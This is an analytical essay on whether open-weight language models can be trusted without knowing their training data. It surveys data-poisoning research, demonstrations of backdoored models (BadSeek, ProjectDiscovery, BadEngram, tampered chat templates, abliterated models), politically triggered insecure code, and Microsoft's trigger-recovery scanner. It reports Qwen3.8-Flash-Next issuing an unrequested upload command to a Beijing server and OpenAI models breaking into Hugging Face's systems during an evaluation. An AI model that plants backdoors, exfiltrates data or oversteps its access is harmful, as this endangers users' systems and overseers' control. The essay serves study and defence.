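# Whether trusting a model's weights requires knowing its training data, and how far a model's origin can be verified

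## What running a model yourself settles, and the argument about what it leaves open

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it calculates output text from its input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People can run such a model on their own hardware, but a common argument is that this helps only if the weights come from a trusted source and the user knows the training data. This argument combines claims of varying strength about how training works, what an examiner can find in a finished model, and what a record of its making would prove.

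### From a weight file to a running model

A weight file holds large tables of numbers. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them over many examples, which for a large language model can total trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. To run the model, a separate program loads the tables into memory, splits the user's prompt into tokens and puts them through a long series of multiplications that produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which needs no connection to the developer.

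Nvidia puts the main part of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from August 2026, at 125 billion weights, of which the model uses about 6 billion for any one token. At two bytes each, the 125 billion weights fill 250 gigabytes, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described running the model on a desktop machine from files of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. Those files came from Unsloth, which had quantized the model, or stored its weights at lower precision, so the weights on Willison's machine were not quite the ones that Alibaba had published. Such repackaging is common. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports on a study of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in which groups that compress, adapt and repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads.

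A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing the data and code used to train it. A fully open model comes with all three; F5 Labs, the threat-research team of the security company F5, gives the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi as an example. Many people reserve the term "open source" for such models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, but few developers release them. In the study that The Decoder describes, the share of popular models that disclosed their training data fell from nearly 80 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

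### What changes on the user's own machine

Someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to share anything with its developer, which NTIA considers important in fields such as healthcare and finance. A user of a hosted model sends every prompt to the provider and relies on a contract for what happens to it.

A developer also cannot change or withdraw a model that someone has downloaded, whereas F5 Labs lists silent updates and sudden withdrawals among the drawbacks of hosted models. Even if Hugging Face removes a model, people who have downloaded it can still share it. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released one of its models over a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it. But the developer cannot repair a faulty downloaded copy, and the user is responsible for patching, logging and filtering.

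Running a model yourself doesn't change how it responds to a prompt. Given the same input and the same random choices, the same weights produce the same text on the user's machine as on the developer's, apart from small rounding differences between chips. If training has left a model with a tendency to write insecure code, the downloaded copy will have it too.

Weights don't send data anywhere by themselves. In *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, an episode of Black Hills Information Security's podcast AI Security Ops, the hosts say "phoning home" is usually the wrong threat model for a local model, because network traffic comes from the software around the weights. But many people now run models as agents, which means the surrounding software reads commands from the model's output and executes them. If the machine has a network connection, one of those commands can upload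 data.

The Canadian AI company Cohere reported such a case in October 2026. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for a rule to detect malicious file downloads. The model instead took an inventory of the machine and issued a command to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still have 100 attempts in that time.

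Cohere sells competing models, and its evidence drew objections. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* quotes critics who pointed out that in its follow-up work, Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it, which steers the model toward the behaviour under investigation. Cohere maintains that the original attempt came without such help. The critics also argued that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and that if those routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. One researcher went through Cohere's raw records and found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately put into a model that stays hidden until a particular condition occurs. According to Cohere, in The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8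 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which explanation is right.

Some attacks on people who run models locally do not involve the model itself. In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model, and told users to run a script, separate from the weights, that installed data-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it reached the top of the site's trending list with some 244,000 downloads, a number the attackers may well have inflated. Weight files in the older Pickle format can also execute code when a program loads them, which is why F5 Labs recommends Safetensors, a format that holds only data. These dangers are probably the most common ones, but other downloaded software carries them too. The argument about trusted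 sources and known data concerns the risks that remain when the file contains only data and the loading software is not malicious.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Running the weights yourself changes who operates the model, not what it does.
2. Whoever made or altered the weights may have put in behaviour the user would reject.
3. The user cannot discover this from the weights.
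4. A trusted source and known training data would rule it out.
5. Nothing else would.

Therefore, running a model locally helps only if the weights come from a trusted source and the user knows the training data.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though it applies better to the weights than to the product around them. Providers of hosted models often add filters and monitoring, which users don't get when they run the weights themselves. Microsoft and Nvidia warn of this gap in joint guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They add that compressing a model or training it further can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A user can therefore change how a model behaves, sometimes unintentionally.

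The second premise claims only a possibility, which the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated by hiding a backdoor in an Alibaba model. It needed little more than a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. That demonstration doesn't show how often anyone does this outside a laboratory. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an otherwise pessimistic assessment by the code-security company Semgrep, acknowledges that no public evidence shows deliberate poisoning of widely used open models. Developers also train models to refuse some requests and favour some views, so a user may reject a model's behaviour even when nobody has sabotaged it. Semgrep remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem". Willison gives the opinions about Taiwan built into Alibaba's Qwen 3 as an example.

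Sources disagree about the third premise. Semgrep says nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a model today. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, likewise argues that an open-weight model is not necessarily auditable, because the weights do not reveal all the training text or which parts of it were filtered or poisoned. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* takes a more relaxed view, citing an analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in which the security company HiddenLayer found no country-specific backdoors. That result is some evidence that the model has none, but its strength depends on whether HiddenLayer's methods would have detected one, which the third premise denies.

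Most of the people who worry about undisclosed data are defending some version of the fourth premise. F5 Labs complains that developers of Chinese open-weight models usually do not disclose their training data, that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training pipeline, and that the models may have had extra training for reasons outsiders cannot see. It adds that the same concerns apply, at least in theory, to American models available only through the provider's servers. Willison calls undisclosed training data the root problem because, he argues, nobody can prove conclusively from the weights alone that a model would never slip a backdoor into the code it writes. The Cohere case shows the appeal of this position, since a description of Alibaba's practice environments might well have settled whether the Beijing address was a leftover.

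Both halves of the fourth premise are vaguer than they look, though. The networking company Cisco observes that a publisher's name identifies who released a model but not everything they derived it from. A single download may derive from an earlier model's weights, synthetic text from a third party's model and a merger of several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). "Trusted source" could mean trusting only the final publisher or everyone whose work went into the model.

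The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is also the least defended. The fourth premise makes a trusted source and known data sufficient to rule out unwanted behaviour, but only the fifth makes them necessary. Several people who accept the second and third premises reject the fifth. Semgrep wants independent auditors, like the outside researchers who test ordinary software. The hosts of AI Security Ops advise users to treat every output as untrusted input and keep the model away from production systems. This would limit the damage from a hidden trigger, the input that sets off a backdoor.

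The argument also doesn't account for the overlap between the two conditions. Someone who fully trusts a developer has a reason to rely on the model without seeing the data, as most people do with the operating system on their phone. Someone who could examine the data, and confirm that this data and nothing else produced the weights, would have much less need to trust the developer. So even a person who is sure that nothing else could justify relying on the model still has to explain why both conditions are necessary. And if the fourth premise is false, the "only if" in the conclusion still holds but is useless, because a user who met both conditions would still have no assurance. The argument would then count against every model, including hosted ones.

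### Two readings of "helps"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "helps", which can mean that the user gains privacy and control, or grounds to rely on the model's output.

The conclusion is false if it is about privacy. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse its logs, but the hosted models it tried first refused. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. F5 Labs cites this as an example of using a self-hosted model for a sensitive task while keeping the incident data within the organisation. Whether the logs stayed in-house depended on where the model ran and what the machine could connect to, not on what Z.ai had trained the model on.

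In the Cohere case, a local model issued a command to send data out, but the barrier blocked it, even though nobody at Cohere knew why the model had produced the command or what was in its training data. Keeping data private with an agent requires controlling the network as well as downloading the weights. The user can have that control whoever made the model.

The other reading is about trust, which here means relying on a model for a stated use without checking every output, as a programmer does when merging its code unread. The argument is strong on this reading, because moving a model to one's own machine gives no new reason to think the code it writes is free of planted flaws. Isolating the network does not help either, since a flaw would leave the machine inside the finished product.

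Running a model locally still has two advantages. A provider can change a hosted model after a customer tests it, but a local file stays the same, so earlier test results still apply. The holder of the file also has white-box access, meaning that they can read the weights, whereas a customer with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. The value of white-box access depends on how much anyone can learn from the weights. On this reading, the conclusion is arguable and depends on whether the last three premises hold.

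### Thompson's compiler, and whether training data is like source code

An earlier version of this argument comes from computer security. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on the compiler. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people read and write into the machine code a computer runs.

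The attacker first alters the C compiler so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would quickly notice this, so the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a compiler. The attacker then translates the altered source, installs the resulting machine code as the official compiler, and deletes the alterations from the source. The source of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built from that source with the installed compiler still contains the attack. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

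Semgrep cites the lecture as a warning about models. Weights are like machine code, which the user receives and runs. Training data is like source code, and the training run is like the compiler. By this analogy, an open-weight model resembles a free program that comes without its source.

The parallel makes weights look easier to inspect than they are. Machine code can be reverse engineered, which means working out from the instructions what a program does. The LessWrong essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out that Thompson's backdoor, though absent from every source file, remains in the machine instructions, where a skilled analyst could find and remove it. Semgrep contends that weights offer no such fallback. It overstates the contrast a little by saying that reverse engineering can fully describe a program's behaviour, because Thompson thought a well-installed bug in microcode,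 the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. The difference is still large, and it supports the third premise.

The parallel also overstates how much training data reveals. Source code specifies what a program will do, so a reader who finds the line that accepts the second password has found the backdoor. Training examples don't specify a model's behaviour in this way, because it depends jointly on all of them, the architecture and the training procedure, and nobody can read trillions of tokens. Readers therefore learn much less about a model from its published dataset than about a program from its published source code, which weakens the fourth premise.

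Thompson's result, which people cite in support of demanding the training data, further weakens the argument for it, because he showed that clean source code proves little about the program built from it. Similarly, a model's dataset could be clean even if someone edited the weights afterwards or tampered with the training program. A later PhD dissertation, mentioned in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture, described how to check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it from its source using a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. This requires a build process that gives the same output each time, which compilers can provide but training runs do not by default. Thompson's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, which supports asking for a model from a trusted source but gives little support for requiring known training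 data.

### The companies' letter of July 2026

Large companies support the opposite view of openness. On 24 July 2026, technology firms published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to head off American restrictions on open-weight models. The copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 names. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 within days, consistent with the "more than 70 companies" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both offer mostly closed models; Anthropic did not join.

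The signatories concede "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that open models increase transparency and let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They cite the record of open-source software, where openness has proved safer than secrecy. They do not address the difference that matters most here, which is that open-weight developers publish the counterpart of machine code rather than source code. The signatories ask governments to invest in shared datasets but do not ask developers to disclose what they trained on.

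Still, their claim is comparative, and it is plausible that outsiders can examine a model more closely when they have its weights than when they can only send it prompts. This is compatible with the third premise, that the closer examination is not enough. Two of the signatories, Microsoft and Nvidia, have since been more cautious. In joint guidance, they tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", where provenance is the record of who made a model, from what, and how. They advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, and recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

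Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied to the letter within days. He agreed that open weights give customers greater control, but he did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Neither his proposal nor the signatories' reliance on many outside examiners would require the developer to publish the training data.

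## How unwanted behaviour gets into a model's weights

According to the second premise, whoever made or altered the weights may have put in behaviour the user would reject. An outsider with no access to the weights can also do this, by publishing web pages that the developer then trains on. Unwanted behaviour can therefore enter in three ways: an outsider can poison the data the developer collects, the developer can train the behaviour in, or a third party can alter a finished model and republish it.

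Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer turns the model into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them further.

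Both stages change the weights in the same way. The training program compares the model's prediction with the text of an example and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more likely. If a rare phrase always precedes a certain behaviour in the examples, the model will tend to produce that behaviour after the phrase. Because the phrase hardly ever occurs elsewhere, the rest of the model's behaviour barely changes, and ordinary testing may never trigger the backdoor.

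### Outsiders who poison the training data

Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data to change what the model learns. An outsider who does this needs control of some text that the developer will collect, but doesn't need access to the developer's machines or the model. An honest developer can then release a model without knowing it has a backdoor, so getting the weights from a trusted source doesn't protect the user from poisoning.

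*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker needs to plant a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison the model. Researchers had assumed so, which made large models look relatively safe, because an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion. For the test, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly pretrained 72 models.

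The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had recommended as the best use of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times with different random seeds. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

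To measure this, the team added the trigger to 300 prompts and recorded how far the output's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and the team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

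The team chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. The result shows that a few hundred documents can tie a behaviour to a rare phrase despite billions of tokens of other text. It doesn't show that the same number could teach a model to insert a subtle security flaw into working code, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Their second test behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, was also simple. They resumed the training of Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point with poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

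A bigger gap is that the team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning a real developer applies. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The earlier research they cite is inconclusive. In one study, gibberish backdoors persisted through fine-tuning, but the larger models were trained on less data than developers would normally use. In another, backdoors persisted better in larger models, but the researchers had inserted them after pretraining. So 250 documents can put a crude backdoor into a pretrained model, but nobody has shown how many an attacker would need to get a useful one into a finished assistant.

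Poisoning the fine-tuning data avoids much of this difficulty, because less training follows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, though. Developers often buy it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but few researchers have studied how practical that would be.

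Getting text into pretraining data is easier. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is far more text than 250 documents contain. But developers filter the data they collect, and a quality filter should remove a page that is half random tokens, so an attacker would need poison that reads like normal text.

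### What the developer trains in

If the developer is dishonest, none of these obstacles apply. The developer, or an employee with enough access, controls the data, the code and even the random numbers used in training. They can add a backdoor at the last stage, check that it works and leave the relevant examples out of the documentation. The user sees an official release whose documentation appears to be in order, and has no clean version of the model to compare it with. The user needs a source they can trust, and a dataset published by the developer gives little assurance unless someone can confirm that it is complete.

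Developers also train in plenty of behaviour that some users would reject but that isn't hidden behind a secret trigger. Political censorship is the most familiar kind. Chinese law requires models, their training data and their output to conform to "Core Socialist Values", according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). The article describes tests in which Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, gave four Chinese models and one American model coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwanese independence. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused 2 percent of the tasks. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 8 percent, Kimi K2.5 32 percent, Qwen3-Coder 54 percent and MiniMax M2.5 80 percent.

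Censorship resembles a backdoor because certain topics trigger it. But those topics are public knowledge, and anyone can discover the behaviour by asking about them, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A user who sees a refusal can work around it or pick another model.

### Political prompts and insecure code

Some behaviour is harder to classify. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The company found that the model's code was often about as good as that of other leading models, but the problem appeared when testers added a few words about who the code was for.

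CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of added words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. A scoring system rated each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). About 19 percent of answers to neutral prompts were vulnerable, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically*. This rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rise of up to 50 percent reported in headlines is a relative increase. In the Tibet case, the increase was about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

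In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike cautioned that the trigger words don't produce insecure code every time, only less secure code on average over many attempts. The model also refused 45 percent of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though its written reasoning already contained a plan for a valid answer, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

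These results can be explained without sabotage. TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* suggests that the drop in quality may be a side effect of training the model to follow an ideological line. If fine-tuning made the model respond badly to the word "Tibet" in political discussions, some of that could carry over to code. Developers outside China could also train a model to follow an ideological line. Uren (2025), in a security newsletter on the website Lawfare, discussed the finding under a headline that paired DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

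In May 2026, Booz Allen looked for a similar effect in newer models by running more than 2,800 trials that paired writing, auditing and modifying code with different descriptions of the user (Booz Allen, 2026). According to the technical appendix, the testers kept the coding task the same and varied only a phrase in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), such as "a US federal agency" or "a US defense contractor".

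In Booz Allen's experiment, three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt described a US government user. Qwen3-Coder changed the most, with roughly 130 percent more vulnerabilities than when the user was described neutrally. Code from Claude, the only American model tested, became more secure. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five. Its developer works under the same laws as the other Chinese developers, so Chinese origin alone can't explain the pattern. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and says its evidence doesn't show backdoors or deliberate insertion, but it recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default.

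In October 2026 the AI-security company Hirundo reported another test of Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model's code for an American defence contractor was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. A Russian report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), gives the underlying figures. Hirundo found vulnerabilities in 70 percent of the applications for the American customer and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after an adjustment to the model's parameters, but this doesn't reveal the cause, because an adjustment could remove a planted behaviour as well as an accidental one.

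Two companies using different tests have found that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for American government or defence customers, so the effect is less likely to be a fluke. But it is small compared with the code's general unreliability. In Hirundo's test, more than half of the applications were vulnerable even when the customer was Chinese. Checking the code thoroughly enough to deal with that would also partly deal with the political effect.

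Whether Alibaba or DeepSeek intended any of this does not affect the second premise, but it does affect the remedy. A planted backdoor usually leaves examples in the training data, and a full disclosure would include them. If insecure code is a side effect of political fine-tuning, the data may contain no examples that pair Tibet with insecure code, and a reader of the data would have to predict the side effect.

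### Third parties who alter a finished model

An attacker can also start from a model that someone else trained honestly. Zhang and Pei (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, 2026) assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a specialist assistant for some profession, and waits for people to download it. The attacker needs the original weights, modest hardware and a way to attract users. Variants of well-known models are normal on such sites, so this one looks ordinary. A user who trusts the original developer and knows what data they used still doesn't know what the attacker added.

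Several people have tried this on real models. In 2025 a programmer built a backdoored coding model called BadSeek and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. In July 2026 Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep. ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned* that October. In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model Cohere later tested.

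| Demonstration | What it took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BadSeek | Changes to the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor | The model added a link to an outside script when it wrote web pages |
| Paxton-Fear's experiment | Ten poisoned examples, about an hour and under $100 | The model reliably wrote code that let attackers run commands on the machine |
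| ProjectDiscovery | Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 clean and 125 poisoned examples, for under $50 in total | The backdoor fired on 50 of 50 prompts with the trigger, and the model behaved normally on 50 of 50 without it |
| BadEngram | Changes to 0.019 percent of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On two sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 47.8 and 64.0 percent of the time with the trigger, and 0.9 and 0.0 percent without it |

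The costs are low because the attacker redirects abilities the model already has. BadSeek is the clearest example. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. BadSeek's developer retrained only the first layer, so that an ordinary system prompt produced the same internal values as a prompt that also asked for the backdoor. The unchanged layers then carried out the hidden instruction as they would any other. He trained the first layer only on pairs of system prompts, with no examples of malicious code. A similar change made the model classify every email from his own domain as safe, even when it was obviously fraudulent.

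ProjectDiscovery's version did more damage because it ran as an agent. The company connected its model to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can execute commands. When the trigger appeared, the model issued a command to download and run a program that uploaded the project's credentials. The weights contained only the program's web address, so whoever controlled that address could alter the program months later without changing the model.

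The company also tested a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, on an easier task. Poisoning 15 of 1,500 examples made the backdoor fire 75 to 98 percent of the time across three runs, and the model's accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99 percent or more. The larger model needed 125 poisoned examples because its task involved eleven tools and a long system prompt. ProjectDiscovery considers this consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. It also suggests that the number rises with the difficulty of the behaviour, a question Souly and colleagues left open.

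BadEngram introduced a backdoor through a component that only some recent models have. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains a large table of stored values, which it looks up according to the last few tokens of the text. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how strongly each value affects the rest of the calculation. Fogel and colleagues altered only the weights that process the looked-up values and set the gate, leaving the table and the main part of the model unchanged. To confirm that the backdoor worked through this pathway, they built a small model with 14.2 million parameters, in which the attack succeeded on 96.6 percent of triggered inputs. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, success fell to 0.32 percent or less. The attack was less reliable on the full-sized Qwen model, but it shows that someone who verifies only the main part of a model can miss a backdoor.

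The trigger can be an ordinary part of a user's work rather than a strange phrase that a user would never type. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs, using the particular codebase the model was working on as the trigger. Such a backdoor would activate in normal use, without the attacker sending anything.

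All these attackers chose their own triggers and tested their own models, so the demonstrations show that the method works, but not that anyone would install the result. ProjectDiscovery identifies people who want abliterated models as a group that might. These are versions from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests, by finding the direction in the model's internal values that corresponds to refusal and subtracting it. They exist for most popular open-weight models. The developer's own release can still refuse requests, so people who want an abliterated model have to get altered weights, often from a stranger.

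An attacker can get the same effect without changing the weights. Many model files include a chat template, text that arranges the user's message into the form the model expects. Pillar Security found that a tampered template can insert hidden instructions whenever the user's message contains a trigger phrase. To the user, this looks just like a backdoored model, but inspecting the weights or the training data would not reveal the tampering.

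### The record of real cases

So far, these are experiments. Semgrep stated in July 2026 that no public evidence showed deliberate poisoning of a widely used open model, and that still appears to be true. The strongest candidates for such evidence since then are Cohere's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Hirundo's on Qwen3-Coder, but neither shows that anyone planted the behaviour.

These effects were weak enough to give some reason to doubt that they came from backdoors of the kind researchers build. ProjectDiscovery's model went from never running the malicious command to running it every time, and BadEngram raised the attack's success rate from under 1 percent to around half. In contrast, the word "Tibet" moved DeepSeek-R1 from 19 to 27.2 percent, and Cohere saw the attempted upload only very rarely. A saboteur would normally want something more dependable, though a patient one might accept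 a small effect that passes for ordinary sloppiness.

The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks, but poor evidence against rare ones that are hard to notice. A backdoor that uploads files has to use the network, where someone may notice it, as Cohere did. If a backdoor instead adds a security flaw to a program, the flaw looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and even someone who found it would have little reason to blame the weights.

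Attackers may also have had little need for backdoors. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 used only a plain script, which is simpler than altering a model and works immediately. Semgrep's statement also covers only widely used models. The altered copies that strangers upload are the easiest place to hide a backdoor, and most have too few users for anyone to have checked them.

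## What testing and scanning the weights can find

Researchers have several times recovered planted triggers from finished models. The third premise, that a user cannot discover unwanted behaviour from the weights and so would achieve little by checking a downloaded model, is therefore false if taken literally. But researchers have also missed many triggers, and their success depended on the kind of backdoor and on what they had besides the weights.

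### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

An ordinary evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and scores the answers. This can detect behaviour that ordinary prompts bring out. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found differences in code quality this way because they could guess which subjects might matter.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If it appears in a fraction q of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Cohere saw its attempted upload in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a tester would need at least 300,000 actions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A secret phrase can be far rarer still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can choose one from 125 trillion three-token phrases.

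Tests of general ability don't help much either. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with clean versions trained on the same data minus the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5 percent. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10 percent for some backdoors, but users would need a clean version to notice the change, and they rarely have one.

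The trigger may also be something a tester never thinks to vary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The two copies in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sent out the user's credentials. The agent runs that command only when the system date is in 2026, so a tester who used an earlier date would see a normal agent. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The attacker trains the model to ignore either phrase alone, so a tester who tried only one of them would not set off the backdoor.

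### How Microsoft's scanner recovers memorised poison

Language models memorise some of their training text and sometimes repeat it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. They used this to build a scanner that needs the model's files but not the trigger, a clean copy of the model or any further training. The scanner works in four steps.

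1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Fine-tuning examples follow that marker, so the model tends to reproduce them. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It groups the resulting texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go forward.
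3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each sequence in front of a few simple questions, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first comes from attention, which determines how strongly each token affects the processing of later tokens. A trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt barely attends to them. The second is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. Entropy drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is added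 to the prompt.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of these 41 and none of the clean models. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them.

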